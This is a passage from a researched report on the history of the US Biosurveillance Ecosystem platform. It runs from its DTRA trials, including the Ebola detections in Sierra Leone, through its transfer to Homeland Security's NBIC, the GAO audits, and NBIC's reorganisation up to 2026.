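EpiViewer, Virginia Tech's graphing program, was also meant for outbreaks already under way. Thorve and colleagues designed it after the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when several organisations had published case counts and forecasts in incompatible formats. Some organisations reported new cases and others running totals, and some counted deaths or hospital admissions. EpiViewer plotted the counts and forecasts on one graph, so an analyst could see which forecasts had stayed close to the real numbers.

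It also estimated when an epidemic had taken off. The program tried every way of cutting the curve in two, fitted a straight line to each part, and chose the cut by comparing the errors of the two lines. This method needs no expert to set a threshold for each disease, but it requires data from both sides of the turning point, so it can date a take-off only afterward.

Thorve and colleagues tested EpiViewer on staff and students at Virginia Tech, who carried out 11 tasks such as uploading and filtering data. They took 24 minutes on average, and 80 per cent had no difficulty. The study measured ease of use but did not test whether people reached better conclusions about an epidemic with EpiViewer than with a spreadsheet.

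### The Ebola results from Sierra Leone

The BSVE came closest to a field success in 2015, when Ebola-positive results arrived from the devices in Sierra Leone. Hannan said in the interview carried by MilitarySpot that no one had planned this. Ebola was not among the six diseases the Defense Threat Reduction Agency listed for the device trials in 2012.

The positive results probably came from FilmArray, a machine that tests one sample for the genetic material of many pathogens at once. Leski, Ansumana and colleagues (2015) reported in *Use of the FilmArray System for Detection of Zaire ebolavirus* that it found Ebola in 6 of 83 people at a small hospital in the city of Bo. This is a good argument for broad tests, since a test for only malaria and dengue would have missed all six.

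The cloud connection also worked for other diseases. Ansumana, Taitt and colleagues (*POINT-OF-NEED DIAGNOSTICS*, 2017) tested 1,570 patients with fever in the same city over two years, using paper strips and an electronic reader that uploaded the results. About 22 per cent tested positive for malaria and 3 per cent for dengue. In a sample of the results, the reader matched readings by eye 95 per cent of the time, which shows that it interpreted the strips much as a person would but doesn't show whether the strips diagnosed patients correctly.

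The trials were fairly large. The research article *Rapid design and fielding of four diagnostic technologies* reports more than 10,000 results. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *The Ultimate Challenge* (2018) cites that article but reports more than 100,000 results, from Sierra Leone, Thailand, Peru and Australia. The larger figure probably contains an extra zero.

By then, Ebola was already known in the area. *Laboratory Response to Ebola* reports that a CDC laboratory had been testing for the virus since August 2014, first in Kenema and then in Bo district itself, and went on to process about 26,000 specimens. Hannan described what an analyst could have done with the new results on the BSVE, such as comparing them with social media, but did not say that any analyst had done so.

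The same devices might have made a big difference a year earlier. Health officials took 85 days after the first case of the West African epidemic to identify the disease as Ebola, according to Huff and colleagues. A broad test in the right clinic could have cut that by weeks, but only if the clinic had the machine before anyone knew it was needed.

### The missing test of warning time

DTRA, NBIC and Digital Infuzion seem never to have published a direct test of the BSVE. Such a test would have measured its false alarms and its lead time, the number of days between its alert and the day officials learned of the outbreak in some other way.

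*Simulation-based Testbed for Bio-Surveillance Systems*, an undated abstract by developers in the programme, calls finding a practical way to test the BSVE prototypes "a central challenge". It proposes adding signs of simulated outbreaks to test data, but reports no results. For example, a tester could add 30 invented tweets and ten invented clinic visits to an ordinary week of data, then count the days until the software detected the outbreak. The tester would know exactly when the outbreak began, which is rarely true of a real one. However, someone has to decide how people would tweet about a disease that does not exist yet, and software may do well simply because the invented tweets resemble those it was designed to detect.

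DTRA could also have kept a dated log of every alert and compared it after a year with the outbreaks that health authorities had confirmed. This would have shown how early the platform flagged outbreaks, which ones it missed, and how many alerts matched no confirmed outbreak. It would have replaced the assumed false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 with a measured one. Kiley said in March 2016 that the platform already had users, so DTRA could have started such a log more than two years before the end of 2018.

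## Transfer to Homeland Security and later fate, 2016–2026

By late 2016 DTRA and NBIC were developing the BSVE together. DTRA had the research programme and technical expertise, and NBIC had analysts who could use such a tool every day. The 2007 law that created the centre requires it to use the best available statistical tools to identify biological events of national concern in as close to real time as practical, according to GAO's *Biodefense* (2023), an audit of NBIC.

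### One list for two agencies

The agencies merged their requirements into one list ranked by priority. They followed the agile method, in which programmers build the top items in short rounds, show users the result and rank the list again. NBIC contributed the perspective of working analysts, and DTRA supplied applications from its research and a secure architecture to run them on.

They also pooled data, including Biofeeds articles that NBIC analysts had checked. NBIC needed such checks for its own work, so the BSVE's developers got training material that would have been expensive to commission.

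The two agencies had somewhat different needs. DTRA defends troops and the country against chemical as well as biological threats, whereas NBIC informs mainly civilian departments about outbreaks. DTRA might therefore give high priority to a feed from nerve agent sensors that NBIC would rank near the bottom. Mui and colleagues, who came from both agencies, wrote that the partnership had "demonstrated value" for each of them, but they gave no example of an outbreak that either had handled better because of it, and they described NBIC's own use of the platform in the future tense.

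### What the platform still lacked in 2017

On 6 July 2017 DTRA published a notice asking companies whether they could maintain and improve the BSVE. They had until 7 August to reply in five pages. The notice was market research and did not commit the agency to buying anything. DTRA would consider another system if a company could show that it was equivalent, and the agency did not want to pay recurring licence fees.

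The Defense Threat Reduction Agency listed a lot of work for a platform that it had first demonstrated in 2013:

- Support: fixing faults, helping users and outside developers, and keeping the help files up to date as developers added applications.
- Infrastructure: better pipelines for taking in data, storage that several software environments could share, and lower cloud bills.
- Security approval: compliance with FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, and all the documents needed for an "authority to operate", an official's formal permission to run a system.
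- A new software development kit, with a location service and support for databases that store the links between items.
- Testing: continuous checks that the analytic tools worked, with written results, and help for independent reviewers of the platform's security and performance.

Some of this is ordinary upkeep, but an agency needs the security approval before it can rely on a system for daily work. DTRA was still asking for the paperwork in mid-2017, more than a year after Kiley had said that the platform had users. The BSVE probably did not yet have full permission from the Pentagon to operate, and may have run on the kind of limited permission that prototypes often get. DTRA was also aiming only for Impact Level 2, which the Pentagon uses for public and other low-sensitivity information. That would have included news and tweets but not patients' records.

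DTRA does not seem to have published any of the written test results that it asked for.

### DTRA's exit

DTRA does not seem to have announced which company it chose, if any. NBIC officials told GAO that their centre took over sole development in 2018. Neither agency appears to have given a public reason for DTRA's departure.

In the 2017 notice, DTRA was looking for a firm to extend the platform to more chemical and biological data, which suggests that it had not been planning to leave for long. It may have handed the prototype to the partner with a daily use for it, as research agencies usually do. The cost of security approval or a change in research priorities may also have contributed, but all of these explanations are guesses.

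NBIC was a small office for such a large platform, and it took over at a bad time. In December 2017 Homeland Security had formed a Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which became NBIC's parent. NBIC lost several employees in the reorganisation, including both federal employees on its strategy and outreach team. Its funding fell in fiscal year 2019. Until 2021 the contract that supplied many of its staff ran on short extensions, some of them for only a month, which made it hard to recruit and keep people. Even in April 2023, after its budget had recovered, NBIC had only six federal employees and about 30 contractors.

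### Over 700 users, or a messaging system

In January 2019 Stark and colleagues at Digital Infuzion called the BSVE "a fully developed capability" and reported that over 700 approved users had access to it. According to GAO's audit, however, only the platform's communication components were operational as of June 2023. NBIC used the BSVE to host Wildfire, an encrypted system through which the centre and approved partners in other agencies exchanged information about biological events. NBIC officials said that the platform would later provide new analytical tools, better data storage and the integration of other agencies' data.

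Both accounts could be true. Neither Digital Infuzion nor GAO has publicly reconciled them, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

Stark and colleagues did not report how many of the 700 approved users logged in, and some may never have done so. In an average year from 2019 to 2022, federal, state and local recipients opened only 16 to 21 per cent of NBIC's emails. If the same share of the BSVE's approved users had been active, they would have numbered about 110 to 150, but the real number could have been much higher or lower. Given the size of NBIC's staff, most of the 700 must have worked elsewhere, and some may have been developers testing their own applications.

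Stark and colleagues also wrote that the 700 had access to "the prototype", which was still undergoing FedRAMP certification with NBIC. Every tool could have worked in a demonstration without any agency having permission to depend on it, so if certification stalled, NBIC would have had a prototype but no operational system.

More than four years passed between the two accounts, and unmaintained software can stop working in that time as websites change their formats and data feeds close. NBIC may also have judged the tools by its own needs, since its officials told GAO that the earlier contract had not provided enough resources for the features they required.

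Stark and colleagues also described the BSVE together with HARBINGER, Digital Infuzion's own biosurveillance platform, which the company based on the BSVE. They listed several features for both products, so the government's version may not have had all of them. HARBINGER also gave the company a commercial reason to present the BSVE as mature. However, DTRA had hoped in 2012 for roughly this kind of private product, one that could outlive government funding. Digital Infuzion did not say in 2019 whether HARBINGER had any customers.

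GAO based its finding on statements from NBIC officials rather than a test of the software. Agencies seldom gain by admitting that a system they have had for five years mostly doesn't work, though these officials might have wanted to justify a new contract. GAO's audit is therefore the better evidence of what NBIC could use in 2023, but it doesn't show that the applications had never worked.

### Why development stalled

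NBIC officials told GAO that the COVID-19 pandemic, the reorganisations in Homeland Security and the inadequate contract had caused the delay. DTRA had started the BSVE because of an earlier pandemic, but COVID-19 kept NBIC's small staff busy with the work that the platform was supposed to make easier.

Lack of money explains less of the delay after 2021, because NBIC's budget was about $16 million a year in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, well above its pre-pandemic level.

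GAO also found weak planning. The parent office issued a five-year strategy for NBIC in 2019 but did not complete the first yearly plan for carrying it out until March 2023, six months before the strategy ended. One milestone in that plan was greater use of Wildfire, the working part of the BSVE. NBIC did not set a target, a deadline or a way of measuring the increase, so it could not have shown whether Wildfire was succeeding.

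Better software would not have given NBIC access to the CDC's raw health data. The CDC collects this data under agreements negotiated with each state and local government, which do not let it share the raw data with other federal agencies. CDC officials told GAO that renegotiating the agreements would be impractical. NBIC therefore relied largely on figures from the CDC's public websites.

The centre had more success with other data sources. Since June 2017 authorised NBIC analysts have been able to see aggregated, de-identified medical data from the Department of Veterans Affairs. They also gained access to the Department of the Interior's reports of sick and dead wildlife and to flight and cargo data from Customs and Border Protection. NBIC bought access to a commercial system with records from ambulance crews and other emergency medical services. These sources could in principle allow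 earlier detection than news stories, because a cluster of emergency calls may come before any journalist hears of an outbreak.

The Department of Health and Human Services had similar trouble. Laws dating back to 2006 required it to create a national network for sharing health data in near real time. GAO found in 2022 that the department had made minimal progress, partly because it had not defined the technical standards that would let different systems exchange data.

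### What NBIC used instead

NBIC's main tool for open-source data was still Biofeeds, the system that had supplied training data for the BSVE in 2016. It collected and categorised about 15,000 articles a day. NBIC had updated the software repeatedly since 2017 and added around 600 feeds in fiscal year 2022. Analysts added articles by hand from subscription websites that the software could not access. NBIC officials said the BSVE would eventually let them analyse Biofeeds data and the wildlife reports together.

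The centre used these and other sources to write its Monitoring List, a summary of current biological events that it emailed every weekday to about 1,500 federal addresses and 650 state, local, tribal and territorial ones. In a 2023 survey of federal recipients, 52 per cent of respondents said they had first learned of an emerging event from an NBIC product. This is the closest GAO's audit comes to measuring early warning, but only 148 of 1,522 recipients replied, and more than half of those worked for Homeland Security.

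Officials at three agencies with their own health data or other sources told GAO that they often knew about an event before NBIC reported it. Both findings can be true, because an emergency manager who reads little about disease may well hear of an outbreak first from NBIC, while a specialist at a health agency has probably already seen it. Neither finding measures the BSVE, because NBIC sent these products by email and through other websites.

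NBIC began reporting on the new coronavirus in early January 2020, soon after the authorities in Wuhan had publicly announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December. It eventually produced more than 2,000 reports and other products on COVID-19. Several federal partners found them particularly helpful in the first months, when little information was available. Officials from Veterans Affairs and the US Geological Survey, for example, valued NBIC's summaries while the CDC was still preparing its public guidance. The BSVE's forecasting and anomaly detection tools probably contributed little to this work, because few of the platform's components were operational even in 2023.

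### The Pentagon's portal for COVID-19

During the pandemic the Pentagon used another platform, the Global Biosurveillance Portal. It belonged to the Pentagon's acquisition office for chemical and biological defence, by then called the Joint Program Executive Office for Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Defense (JPEO-CBRND). The office's 2020 fact sheet, *Global Biosurveillance Portal (GBSP)*, describes an unclassified website where users across the government could share data and display them as map layers, including confirmed cases, deaths and the emergency measures in force.

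The office added 15 data layers for COVID-19 and integrated dashboards from the World Health Organization and Johns Hopkins University. Its new users included the White House Medical Unit and the CDC. It was also working with the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center on models to predict the spread of the disease and the supply of medical and consumer goods. Most of this provided situational awareness by showing commanders where the known cases were, but the portal did not detect the outbreak itself.

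The portal was already a "program of record", meaning the Pentagon had formally approved it as an acquisition programme and planned its funding. The BSVE seems never to have reached that stage at the Pentagon, where it drew on research money. This may help to explain why the portal was ready for wide use in 2020 and the BSVE was not.

The trade publication Army Technology reported that the same acquisition office had collaborated on the BSVE, so some BSVE software could have passed into the portal. But JPEO-CBRND named ECS Federal and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as its industry partners. It also listed NBIC and about a dozen other partners, but did not list DTRA or Digital Infuzion or mention the BSVE. Both platforms offered maps, shared data and add-on applications, but these features are too common to indicate shared code.

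### From the 2023 contract to December 2026

NBIC and Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate awarded a new contract for the BSVE in the winter of 2023, with more resources than the old one. They met the contractor that June to start work. GAO did not name the company or give the contract's value. NBIC does not seem to have since reported what the contractor delivered, so there is no good public evidence that the BSVE's analytical tools ever went into service or that the department cancelled the platform.

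NBIC's planning did improve. In February 2025 its parent office gave GAO a new strategy for fiscal years 2025 to 2029 and a plan for carrying out its first part in 2025 and 2026. The plan included milestones and timeframes for each objective. GAO closed its recommendation as implemented after checking whether NBIC had set proper goals, which is a much easier test than whether it had met them.

The parent office then lost its functions and funding. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026), a post on a blog about chemical security, reported in May 2026 that the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office no longer existed and that its staff had gone to other parts of Homeland Security. The official explanation of the department's 2026 spending law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, supports this, showing that Congress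 transferred the office's functions and placed NBIC under the Office of the Secretary and Executive Management, part of the department's headquarters. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* identifies the law as Public Law 119-86.

The accompanying table appears to give NBIC about $24 million, 50 percent more than in 2023. Congress also told the Secretary to explain within 90 days how the department would prevent "degradation" of the old office's work. Coyle expected that work to lose influence because a civil service coordinator would replace the assistant secretary who had led it. He also pointed out that the statute establishing the office was still in force and needed rewriting.

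The change came in a year when Homeland Security was shut down for lack of funding. The shutdowns lasted 122 days in fiscal year 2026, including 14 February to 30 April, and delayed major projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the BSVE was among those projects.

NBIC may have to move again. According to the consultancy CT Strategies, the President's budget for fiscal year 2027 proposed a separate weapons of mass destruction office within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that would include NBIC. In June 2026 the House committee told the department to keep the current budget structure for its headquarters offices, including the one that now houses NBIC. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), published on 30 July, still lists the centre among the parts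 of Homeland Security responsible for disease surveillance.

Other agencies had meanwhile developed their own early-warning systems. A CDC team scans news and social media for possible threats and checks them with a network of partners, which is much of what DTRA had wanted the BSVE to help analysts do. After COVID-19, the government also invested in testing samples from travellers and sewage, according to IFP, a think tank. These tests detect the pathogen itself, so they can reveal infections that no one has written about.

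By 2026 the CDC's wastewater system covered about 1,500 treatment sites, but CDC officials told GAO that it had depended entirely on one-time funding. Experts GAO consulted said that current wastewater methods focus on known pathogens. CDC officials and the experts agreed that finding new diseases still depended on "astute clinicians", who can call a health department about a strange case before it shows up in the data.
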